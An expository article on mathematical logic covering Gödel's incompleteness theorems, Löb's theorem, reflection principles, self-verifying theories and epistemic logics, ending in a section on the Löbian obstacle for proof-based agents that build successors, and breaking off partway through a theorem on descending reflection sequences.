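# Trust in a formal theory's own consistency: what a reasoner can prove and what it can learn

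## Formal theories, consistency and soundness

A formal theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by fixed rules of proof. A reasoner, human or machine, can accept whatever such a theory proves. The reasoner may then ask whether the theory could yield a contradiction, or whether its theorems are true. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and a 1955 theorem of Martin Löb's sets a stricter limit on what such a theory can prove about its own reliability. Neither result settles whether the reasoner may add the theory's reliability as an axiom, or come to trust the theory gradually, as people come to trust a conjecture that has survived many tests. These questions belong to mathematical logic and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents.

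### Theories and proofs

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, the usual logical symbols, and variables. Three is written 0′′′, and logicians call such a name a numeral. PA is a first-order theory, which means its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers.

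The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as seven simple axioms plus induction. Zero is not the successor of any number, numbers with the same successor are equal, every number except zero is the successor of some number, and four equations govern addition and multiplication. Induction adds an axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of all numbers. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given string of symbols is one of them.

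A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 is written formally as 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. One axiom for addition is x + y′ = (x + y)′, which gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Another is x + 0 = x, which gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting this into the first equation turns its right-hand side into 0′′. Checking a proof is always mechanical. Finding one is harder, because although a program can list all the theorems of PA one after another, no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it will ever appear on the list.

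A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently, when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. A theory of arithmetic is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but some consistent theories are not sound, as an example below will show.

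Most mathematicians believe that PA is sound. The usual argument, given in Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), is that the natural numbers satisfy every axiom of PA, so no contradiction can follow from those axioms. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, the set theory customarily used as the foundation of mathematics, and in much weaker systems. However, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected PA might turn out to be inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found an inconsistency, but he withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each spotted a fatal error. A reasoner that relies on PA alone cannot give the usual argument for soundness, because the argument assumes that every formula of arithmetic, however many alternations of "for all" and "there exists" it contains, expresses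 a definite property of numbers, and PA cannot state this assumption in full.

### Turning proofs into numbers

PA is about numbers, but a claim about PA's proofs is about strings of symbols. Gödel connected the two by giving every string a code number. In the scheme of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the mark ′ has 2 and the equals sign has 5, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so a string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the string 0′. Proofs are sequences of formulas and can be coded in the same way.

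We can calculate whether a number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y, and there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when it does. When particular numerals are substituted for x and y, PA proves the resulting sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The provability predicate Prov(y) means that there is some x with Prf(x, y). "φ is provable", in this arithmetical sense, is usually written □φ.

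The predicate is asymmetric because it begins with "there exists". If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because it can verify the code of the proof. If φ has no proof, PA may be unable to prove this, because the search for a code never ends. The sentence Con(T), "T is consistent", is a claim of this second kind. It is ¬□(0 = 1), where □ stands for provability in T, and it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

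The choice of provability formula matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof with a smaller code establishes the negation of φ. If PA is consistent, Rosser's predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. Yet PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in Rosser's sense. PA has a proof of ¬(0 = 1) with some definite code, so it remains only to check that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. This result gives no reassurance about PA's consistency, because Rosser's definition ignores any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code than that. Con(T) therefore always means the sentence built from the ordinary predicate.

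### Grades of trust

The table lists claims that someone who trusts a theory T might accept about it, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Form | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finitary consistency | Con(T)(n), a separate claim for each n | T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols |
| Consistency | Con(T), a single sentence | T has no proof of a contradiction of any length |
| Local reflection | □φ → φ, for each sentence φ | If T proves φ, then φ |
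| Uniform reflection | ∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ with a free variable x | For any number x, if T proves that φ holds of x, then φ does hold of x |

A free variable, such as x in "x is even", stands for an unspecified number; inside the box in the last row, x is replaced by the numeral for its value. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes reflection over T as roughly the claim that whatever T proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences of arithmetic, so this claim can't be written directly as the single sentence "all theorems of T are true". The schemas instead use φ itself in place of "φ is true", and therefore need a separate axiom for every φ.

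Each grade implies the ones above it in the table. Uniform reflection implies local reflection because a sentence is a formula φ(x) in which x does not occur free. Local reflection implies Con(T) because one instance of the schema is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Arithmetic refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) is false. Con(T) rules out proofs of a contradiction of any length, including length n.

None of these steps reverses. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, recall the well-known fact that uniform reflection is properly stronger than local reflection. Local reflection covers each of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but it does not supply the single statement about all x. Similarly, the claims Con(T)(n), taken one by one, do not supply Con(T).

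### A search that never halts

Consistency can also be stated without coding formulas as numbers. Suppose a program applies the axioms and rules of PA in every possible way, lists the theorems as they appear, and stops if it ever reaches 0 = 1. PA is consistent if and only if this program runs forever. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes the same search for ZFC. It also presents an explicit Turing machine, a bare mathematical model of a computer, with 7,910 states, which are something like lines of a program. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. The machine tests a statement about graphs instead of listing theorems. The statement is due to Harvey Friedman, and its truth would imply that ZFC is consistent.

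Later machines do the search directly and are far smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 215-state machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov, dated 21 October 2026, that goes through the proofs of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Matthew House produced a 372-state machine in February 2026 that does the same for a simpler set theory into which one can translate all the theorems of PA. If either machine runs forever, PA is consistent.

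So the consistency of a powerful theory T can depend on whether a program short enough to print on a page or two ever halts. If it halts, T is inconsistent. Con(T) is the claim that it never will. A long run without a halt proves only a bounded claim. If the program tries candidate proofs in order of length, Con(T)(n) amounts to its not having halted by the time it has tried every string of n symbols.

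### Numbers that no numeral names

Models make the difference between "each n" and "all x" easier to see. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The natural numbers are the intended, or standard, model of PA, but PA also has others. Add to PA a new name c, with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on for every natural number. Any proof of a contradiction from these axioms would use only finitely many of them, and those are all true in the natural numbers if c names a large enough number, so no such proof exists. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, so there is a structure that satisfies all of PA and contains an element different from every ordinary number. Logicians call such elements non-standard numbers, and they come after all the ordinary ones.

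A theorem of PA holds in every model of PA, so a proof that all x have some property P also covers the non-standard numbers in any model that has them. Separate proofs of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on cover only the standard numbers. Let P(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". If PA is consistent, it proves P(n) for every numeral n, since checking whether n codes such a proof is a finite computation, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove that all x have P. Some model of PA therefore contains an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". That element is non-standard, and nobody could decode it into an actual finite proof.

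The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this theory. If it proved a contradiction, PA would refute the extra axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the theory is unsound, because the extra axiom is false. It even proves its own inconsistency, since it has the axiom that PA is inconsistent and any proof in PA is also a proof in the larger theory.

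PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the search through PA's proofs halts, but for each particular number of steps, it also proves that the search has not halted by then. Gödel called theories without this defect ω-consistent, and the example shows that a consistent theory can fail to be ω-consistent. The worry also extends to theories that were not constructed to have the defect. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) mentions an argument that ZFC's natural numbers might include non-standard ones, so that a machine could halt "in ZFC" after a non-standard number of steps while the real machine never halts.

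The falsehood in the example is a claim that something exists. It could not have been a claim that all numbers have a property which calculation can check, because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false claims of that kind. If it proved one, some number would be a counterexample, and the theory could prove that too, which would make it inconsistent. Łełyk and Nicolai record the formal counterpart, that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection, local or uniform, restricted to universal sentences of this simple kind. Consistency does not guarantee that other kinds of theorem are true. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), but local reflection for PA + ¬Con(PA) fails because the theory proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA). The consistency of T is therefore not enough for a reasoner to conclude that a program halts when T proves that it does.

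### Trusting the theory one reasons with

A reasoner is reflectively consistent when, judging itself by its own standards, it approves of using them. This differs from the consistency of a theory. PA may well be free of contradictions, yet a reasoner whose only standard is "accept what PA proves" may find nothing in PA that supports relying on it. To approve of relying on PA by that standard, the reasoner would need PA to prove that PA's theorems are true, or at least that they never contradict each other.

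In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel argued that nobody can set up a definite system of axioms and rules, claim to perceive with mathematical certainty that they are all correct, and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent. Their consistency does not follow from the axioms, so the system leaves out a piece of mathematics that this person accepts.

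A reasoner over T might come to trust T by means other than proof inside T. It could adopt Con(T) or a reflection schema as a new axiom, but it would then be working in a stronger theory and could ask whether to trust that one. Or it could learn to trust T by assigning probabilities to sentences and revising them as it computes, as logical inductors do. Which of these methods will work depends partly on how strong a claim about T the reasoner wants to accept.

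## Why a theory cannot prove its own soundness

If a theory T is sound, every instance of local reflection, □φ → φ, is true, but T can prove very few of them. By Löb's theorem, a consistent, sufficiently strong theory proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. Gödel's theorem that T cannot prove Con(T) is a special case.

### Three conditions on provability

Let T be a consistent theory that includes PA. The argument relies on three facts about T's provability predicate. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated them in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them.

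- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can verify the code of any given proof of φ. D2 holds because T can prove that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ, and adding ψ as the last line, gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T. For D3, T has no specific proof to check, only the assumption that some proof of φ exists, so T must prove that the check succeeds for every such proof. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts this argument for PA at about a dozen pages.

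The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. By the diagonal lemma, for every formula P(x) there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ P(⌜S⌝), where ⌜S⌝ is the numeral for the code of S. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get when we replace the free variable in the formula with code n by the numeral for n. A program can compute d, so arithmetic can express it. Let a be the code of the formula P(d(x)), and let S be P(d(a)). We get S by putting the numeral for a into the formula with code a, so d(a) is the code of S. S therefore amounts to the claim that P holds of S's own code.

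### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable in T if T proves H ↔ □H, where □H means that H is provable in T. Löb proved in 1955 that it is. He showed that whenever T proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ, and T proves □H → H because it proves the equivalence.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists. We have derived his existence by supposing that S is true, which is enough to establish S. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Provability does not automatically give truth, so the proof has to assume □φ → φ where the paradox takes truth for granted.

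Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence S. Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from the left-to-right half of line 1 by D1.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □S → □□S, which is D3.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption.
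8. □S → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □S, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The converse is easy, since a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any sentence ψ. So T proves the reflection statement only for its own theorems. If PA does not prove a conjecture, it also does not prove that the conjecture would be true if PA proved it, so an agent that acts only on PA's proofs cannot accept a report that a proof exists in place of the proof itself.

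Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which logically implies □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove this reflection statement, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. In this case line 1 makes S equivalent to ¬□S, the sentence Gödel used in 1931.

This reasoning can also be carried out within T, so T proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ. When φ is 0 = 1, this is equivalent to "if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T)". Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the modal logic GL, which is based on this law and the counterparts of the three conditions, captures all the general propositional principles about provability that PA can prove.

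A proof of Con(T) inside T would be weak evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. The lack of such a proof is a more serious problem for Hilbert's programme, which aimed to prove the consistency of strong theories by weak and uncontroversial means. If ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), neither can any theory whose theorems are all provable in ZFC.

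### Why the argument from truth fails

The obvious way to prove that T is sound is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Induction on the length of a proof then shows that every line is true. But induction in PA applies only to properties that a formula can express, so carrying out this argument in PA requires a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences.

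By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetic formula True(x) defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Suppose T proved True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). But T also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so T would be inconsistent. Even if True(x) only has to be correct, and T need not prove that it is, L is a counterexample because L is true exactly when True(⌜L⌝) is false.

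PA has partial definitions of truth. For any fixed limit on how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in a sentence, some formula defines truth for the sentences within that limit. But PA's proofs may contain formulas of any complexity, so no single one of these definitions covers them all.

Adding a new symbol for truth only partly solves the problem. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, points out that a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate brings back the contradiction, while a restricted one covers only reasoning in the old theory. The restricted predicate can be used to prove that PA is sound, but the proof belongs to a larger theory and does not establish that theory's soundness.

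Weaver proposes replacing truth with assertibility, the property a sentence has when there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms include "capture", φ → "φ is assertible", for every φ, but not the converse, "release". With these axioms, the induction on proofs works. The extended theory proves that its axioms are assertible and that its rule of inference preserves assertibility, so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the extended theory proves no false sentence of arithmetic.

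The theory gives up release, the step from "φ is assertible" to φ, and the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences about assertibility. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture and not assertible by its own content, so the theory proves ¬L. With release, the theory could also prove that L is not assertible, since otherwise L would hold. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent. Without release, the theory cannot pass from "this theory's consistency is assertible" to "this theory is consistent". It also cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible, because it proves that all its theorems are assertible, and its own consistency would follow. This is a weaker form of trust than local reflection.

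### Taking reflection as an axiom

Since T cannot prove its reflection statements, we might try to build a theory that has its own reflection statements as axioms. Let T* be PA together with the axiom "if T* proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. This definition can refer to T* because the diagonal lemma provides a formula for "provable in T*" that takes the new axioms into account. A program can list these axioms, and T* satisfies the three conditions. Let □ now stand for provability in T*. T* proves □φ → φ for every φ, because these are its axioms, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

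A single self-referential axiom can make a theory inconsistent. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) discusses a kind of axiom first described by Stephen Kleene, which states that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom to PA produces a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

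In PA plus reflection for PA, by contrast, the box refers to provability in PA, not in the enlarged theory, so if PA is sound, all the new axioms are true. The enlarged theory proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, and one can repeat the step by adding reflection for the enlarged theory.

### How much the proof depends on its premises

The second theorem depends on more than this short derivation suggests. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, argues that it depends on the provability predicate, the sentence chosen to express consistency, the theory, the coding of formulas as numbers, and the formula that defines the axioms.

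Andrzej Mostowski devised a provability predicate that satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2. Under it, a number counts as a proof of φ only if it is not also a proof of 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense, since the definition excludes it. D2 fails because a proof of φ and a proof of φ → 0 = 1 may both count while the proof they combine into does not, and PA cannot rule out that such a pair exists. As with Rosser's predicate, we learn nothing about PA from this consistency proof.

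D2 is nevertheless stronger than Gödel's theorem requires. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025) replaces it with two weaker principles. The first is that if T proves φ ↔ ψ, then T proves □φ ↔ □ψ. The second is that T proves □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ). Take Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. T proves □G → □¬□G by the first principle and □G → □□G by D3, so it proves □G → □(¬□G ∧ □G) by the second principle. Since ¬□G ∧ □G is equivalent to 0 = 1, T proves □G → □(0 = 1) by the first principle. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G, hence G, hence □G, and would be inconsistent.

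D3 can also be weakened. Kurahashi shows that if D2 holds, Löb's theorem still holds when a weaker law such as □φ → □□□φ replaces D3. Cheng reports that for some ways of defining a theory's axioms, D3 fails and the theory still cannot prove the resulting consistency sentence. So the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Formulas that do not express provability can also satisfy the three derivability conditions. One example is "x is the code of a sentence"; proving this is an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*. For this formula, the second theorem implies that T cannot prove that "0 = 1" is not a sentence, which is unsurprising because "0 = 1" is a sentence.

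The second theorem also depends on how consistency is expressed. Gödel's original version was "some formula is not provable", which is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable" for the ordinary predicate. The two may not be equivalent for unusual predicates. Cheng cites one that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 and for which T proves Gödel's version. Kurahashi concludes that the second theorem is a collection of theorems, each with its own conditions.

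Gödel's second theorem can be proved without the diagonal lemma, so the result does not depend on a self-referential sentence. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that for a consistent theory T with basic arithmetic there is a number L such that T never proves, of any particular number, that printing it takes a program longer than L. Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used this in 2010 to prove the second theorem. Only finitely many programs have length at most L, so if N is larger than the number of such programs, at least one of the numbers from 1 to N needs a longer program.

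Suppose exactly one of the numbers from 1 to N needs a program longer than L to print it. Running the shorter programs until they had printed all the other numbers would identify it, and T could then prove that this particular number needs a program longer than L. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove this if T is consistent. So if T could prove Con(T), it could prove that at least two numbers need longer programs, then by the same reasoning at least three, and eventually that all N do. T would then be inconsistent, because it can also prove that a very short program prints 1.

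The theorem also requires that a program can list the axioms. Karl-Georg Niebergall found a theory that includes PA and proves a natural formulation of its own consistency. It consists of the sentences that follow both from PA plus uniform reflection for PA and from PA plus all true sentences that say every number has some property a program can check. No program can list all those true sentences, so the theory is little help to a reasoner that has to compute its conclusions.

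### Feferman's definition of the axioms

In 1960 Solomon Feferman changed the formula that picks out the axioms of PA but kept the same theory and notion of proof. His formula is true of x if x is the code of an axiom of PA and no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to x. If PA is consistent, every axiom meets the second condition, so the formula picks out exactly the axioms of PA.

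A formula can define the axioms of PA so that an axiom passes only if the axioms up to and including it, ordered by code, are consistent. PA can prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its axioms, so for each axiom, it can prove that the axiom passes. PA also proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that pass. A proof of a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the one with the largest code passed only because the axioms up to that point are consistent. When this formula replaces the ordinary definition of the axioms, "PA is consistent" becomes a theorem of PA.

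D1 and D2 still hold for the new predicate, but D3 fails. Under the ordinary definition, we can check by calculation whether something is an axiom. Under Feferman's definition, we must also establish that no contradiction follows from a certain set of sentences. PA cannot always establish this for the axioms used in a proof of φ, given only that such a proof exists.

If PA were inconsistent, Feferman's formula would leave out the axioms that cause the inconsistency and define a smaller, consistent theory, so his consistency sentence would still be true. PA also cannot prove that the formula includes all of its axioms, because the ordinary Con(PA) would then follow. Someone who doubts PA therefore learns nothing from this proof, because it only shows the consistency of a set of axioms that was selected by a consistency test.

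### Theories too weak for the theorem

A theory can also prove its own consistency, in the ordinary sense, if it is weak enough, but dropping induction from PA does not make it weak enough. Without induction, PA reduces to its seven simple axioms, a theory called Q, which is too weak for the usual proof of the three conditions. Pavel Pudlák nevertheless proved that no consistent theory that includes Q and has a listable set of axioms can prove its own consistency. As *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) explains, he showed that a counterexample would lead to a second theory that satisfies the conditions and for which the theorem would also fail.

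The theories that avoid the theorem do not prove that all arithmetical operations are total. A theory proves multiplication total if it proves that for all x and y there is a number z with x × y = z. A theory can instead treat multiplication as a relation among numbers and prove, for example, that the order of the factors makes no difference, without proving that every pair of numbers has a product.

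Since 1993, Dan Willard has studied what he calls self-justifying theories, which are consistent theories that prove their own consistency. How much arithmetic such a theory can keep depends on its proof method. Ordinary proof systems use modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Willard reports that with these systems, no natural theory that proves even the successor operation total can prove its own consistency. Semantic tableaux, a method that doesn't use modus ponens, proves a sentence by showing that every attempt to construct a counterexample fails. Some theories that prove addition total can prove that no tableau proof leads from their axioms to a contradiction.

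Willard's earlier paper, *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), calls the totality of multiplication, meaning that any two numbers have a product, the "trigger-point" at which the tableau version of Gödel's theorem takes effect. Multiplication differs from addition partly in how fast it produces large numbers. Doubling a number n times adds n binary digits to it. Starting with 2 and squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, so a short proof can establish that numbers with astronomically many digits exist. Gödel's argument needs numbers that encode proofs about proofs, and a theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist may be unable to complete the argument.

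In Willard's systems the consistency statement is an axiom of Kleene's self-referential kind, so its proof is one line long. Showing that adding the axiom keeps the system consistent requires an argument from outside the system. His systems can also prove versions of all of PA's theorems that say every number has some checkable property. But the argument that such a system is consistent assumes those theorems are true, which amounts to assuming that PA is consistent, so someone who does not already trust PA has no reason to accept it. Willard defends the systems on practical grounds. He argues that engineering has little need for short proofs that numbers like 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exist, while a reasoner needs some grasp of its own consistency.

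Pakhomov found a theory that proves its own consistency without a self-referential axiom. It is a weak set theory with an axiom for each n asserting that the number n exists, but it does not prove that every number has a successor. Any finite set of its axioms holds in some finite structure, so those axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. Since any proof uses only finitely many axioms, the whole theory is consistent. Most of Pakhomov's work goes into showing that the theory itself can prove a sentence expressing its consistency.

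At least one of D1, D2 and D3 must fail for Pakhomov's theory, since Gödel's argument would otherwise apply. D2 could fail because it requires joining two proofs, which gives a longer proof with a larger code, and the theory cannot prove in general that this larger number exists. This weakness also affects ordinary mathematics, since in this theory two sets can exist without the set of all pairs drawn from them. A reasoner that wants to use PA, or even Q, cannot get self-verification this way.

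### Knowledge and belief

Löb's proof does not require the box to mean provability. Logicians also use operators like the box for knowledge and belief, writing Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The usual principles for K and B closely match the three conditions.

| Condition on provability | Principle for knowledge | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | Necessitation | The agent knows every theorem of the logic |
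| D2 | Distribution | If the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ |
| D3 | Positive introspection | If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ |

The logic S4 consists of these principles and the truth axiom, Kφ → φ. S5 adds negative introspection, which says that if an agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ. KD45 is the usual logic of belief. Because beliefs can be false, it replaces the truth axiom with a requirement that beliefs be consistent, and it includes both kinds of introspection.

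Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that S4, S5 and KD45 all become inconsistent once their language contains self-referential sentences of the kind Löb used. S4 and S5 have the truth axiom for every φ. This is the reflection schema with K in place of □, so Löb's theorem makes every φ a theorem, as it did for T*. KD45 proves that the agent does not believe 0 = 1, so it proves B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, and necessitation then gives B(0 = 1), which contradicts the requirement that beliefs be consistent.

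In their usual form, S4, S5 and KD45 have no diagonal lemma and are consistent. Ahrenbach argues that a logic of human reasoning should include self-referential sentences because people can understand them, as in "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". He also points out that logicians already define common knowledge self-referentially: φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. The analogy is weak because that definition can be added to S5 without contradiction, whereas Löb's sentence refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional, which works like a negation.

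Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection. They must also drop negative introspection, since for knowledge it implies positive introspection when combined with the truth axiom. The logics keep the truth axiom, consistency of belief, distribution and necessitation. They add a condition linking belief to knowledge, which in the stronger logic allows an agent to believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.

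If we drop introspection, the belief principles of necessitation, distribution and consistency are jointly consistent, provided PA is consistent. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, and PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in its sense. If we read the predicate as "the agent believes", it therefore obeys all three principles, in a language where the diagonal lemma supplies every self-referential sentence.

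The repair fails for knowledge. The textbook account in *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes the Knower paradox, which does not use positive introspection. Let G be a sentence for which the logic proves G ↔ ¬KG. The truth axiom gives KG → G, and G implies ¬KG, so KG implies its own negation and the logic proves ¬KG. Since ¬KG is equivalent to G, the logic also proves G, and necessitation then gives KG, which contradicts ¬KG. Ahrenbach uses small models to show that Löb's theorem does not follow in the new logics, but those models contain no sentence like G. If the logics are to include self-reference, as Ahrenbach wants, they must also give up or restrict either the truth axiom or necessitation.

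For some notions of belief, we cannot give up positive introspection. Suppose a program can decide which mathematical sentences a certain person believes, and that these beliefs are consistent with PA. The sentences that PA proves from these beliefs form a theory, and "follows from my beliefs" is its provability predicate. D3 holds as a fact about proofs, even if the person has little insight into their own mind. By Löb's theorem, if it followed from the person's beliefs that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from them, then 1 + 1 = 3 would follow from them.

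## Agents that act on proofs and cannot endorse their successors

A reasoner can use a theory without being able to prove it sound. The lack of a proof becomes a practical problem when the reasoner has to decide whether to let something else act on the same theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013). They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs and can build other agents would approve of building one like itself. A program that rewrites its own code faces the same decision, because the rewritten program is in effect a successor.

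### The rule and the obstacle

Agent A has a theory T and a goal G, which is a sentence about its world. A takes an action a only if T proves a → G, "if A takes this action, then G". One available action is to build a second agent, B, with the same theory, goal and rule.

To build B, A must prove "if A builds B, then G". Suppose A knows B's design perfectly. Then T can prove two things about what follows if A builds B:

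1. B will take some action b.
2. B will take b only if □(b → G), that is, only if T proves that b secures the goal.

So A can prove that B will take some action b for which b → G is provable. If A could infer b → G from □(b → G), it could conclude G, since B takes b. But this inference requires an instance of local reflection for every action B might take, and by Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for b only if it already proves b → G. A can therefore approve of B only if it can work out beforehand that each action B might take would achieve G. This inability to trust the conclusions of an agent that uses the same theory is called the Löbian obstacle.

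The obstacle arises with proofs that A has not seen. If B hands over a complete proof of b → G, A can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. A can also approve of B if it can simulate B and find out what B will do. But an agent usually builds a successor to find proofs that the agent could not find itself, or could not find in time.

### Running out of theories

Suppose the agents can print numbers, and the goal is never to print one that isn't prime. Agent A uses PA. It may print 7, because PA proves that 7 is prime. May it build B, which prints a number only when PA proves it is prime?

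For example, A would have to rule out that B prints 4. B prints 4 only if PA proves that 4 is prime. PA also proves that 4 is 2 × 2, so B could print 4 only if PA were inconsistent. PA does not prove Con(PA), so A cannot rule this out and will not build B, even though A itself would print 4 under the same circumstances.

A stronger theory removes the difficulty for one generation. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ together with the axiom Con(Tₖ). An agent that uses T₁ can build one that uses PA, because T₁ proves that PA never proves that a composite number is prime. An agent that uses T₂ can build the T₁ agent, even though the T₁ agent may go on to build another. The consistency axiom is enough here because the goal requires only that every printed number have a property that can be checked by calculation. For more complicated goals, each theory would need a reflection principle for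 the one below it instead of a consistency axiom.

Each agent must give its successor a weaker theory than its own. With the four theories T₀ to T₃, the first agent can have three successors, and the last one must do the work itself. In general, n + 1 theories allow n successors.

An infinite stack does not fix this. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₖ. It proves Con(Tₖ) for each k, so its agent can choose k to be a million and start a line of a million and one successors. The agent can choose any k, however large, but the line that follows is always finite. Mathematicians can continue the stack past T_ω using ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is also finite.

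### Descending forever

An agent that is to have successors indefinitely needs a list of theories with no bottom. The logician Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could produce such a list, in which each theory is consistent and proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer. The numbering now runs downwards, so T₀ is the first agent's theory. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the theorem in two parts:

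- There is a computable sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of sound theories, each including PA and having axioms that a program can list, such that for each n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).
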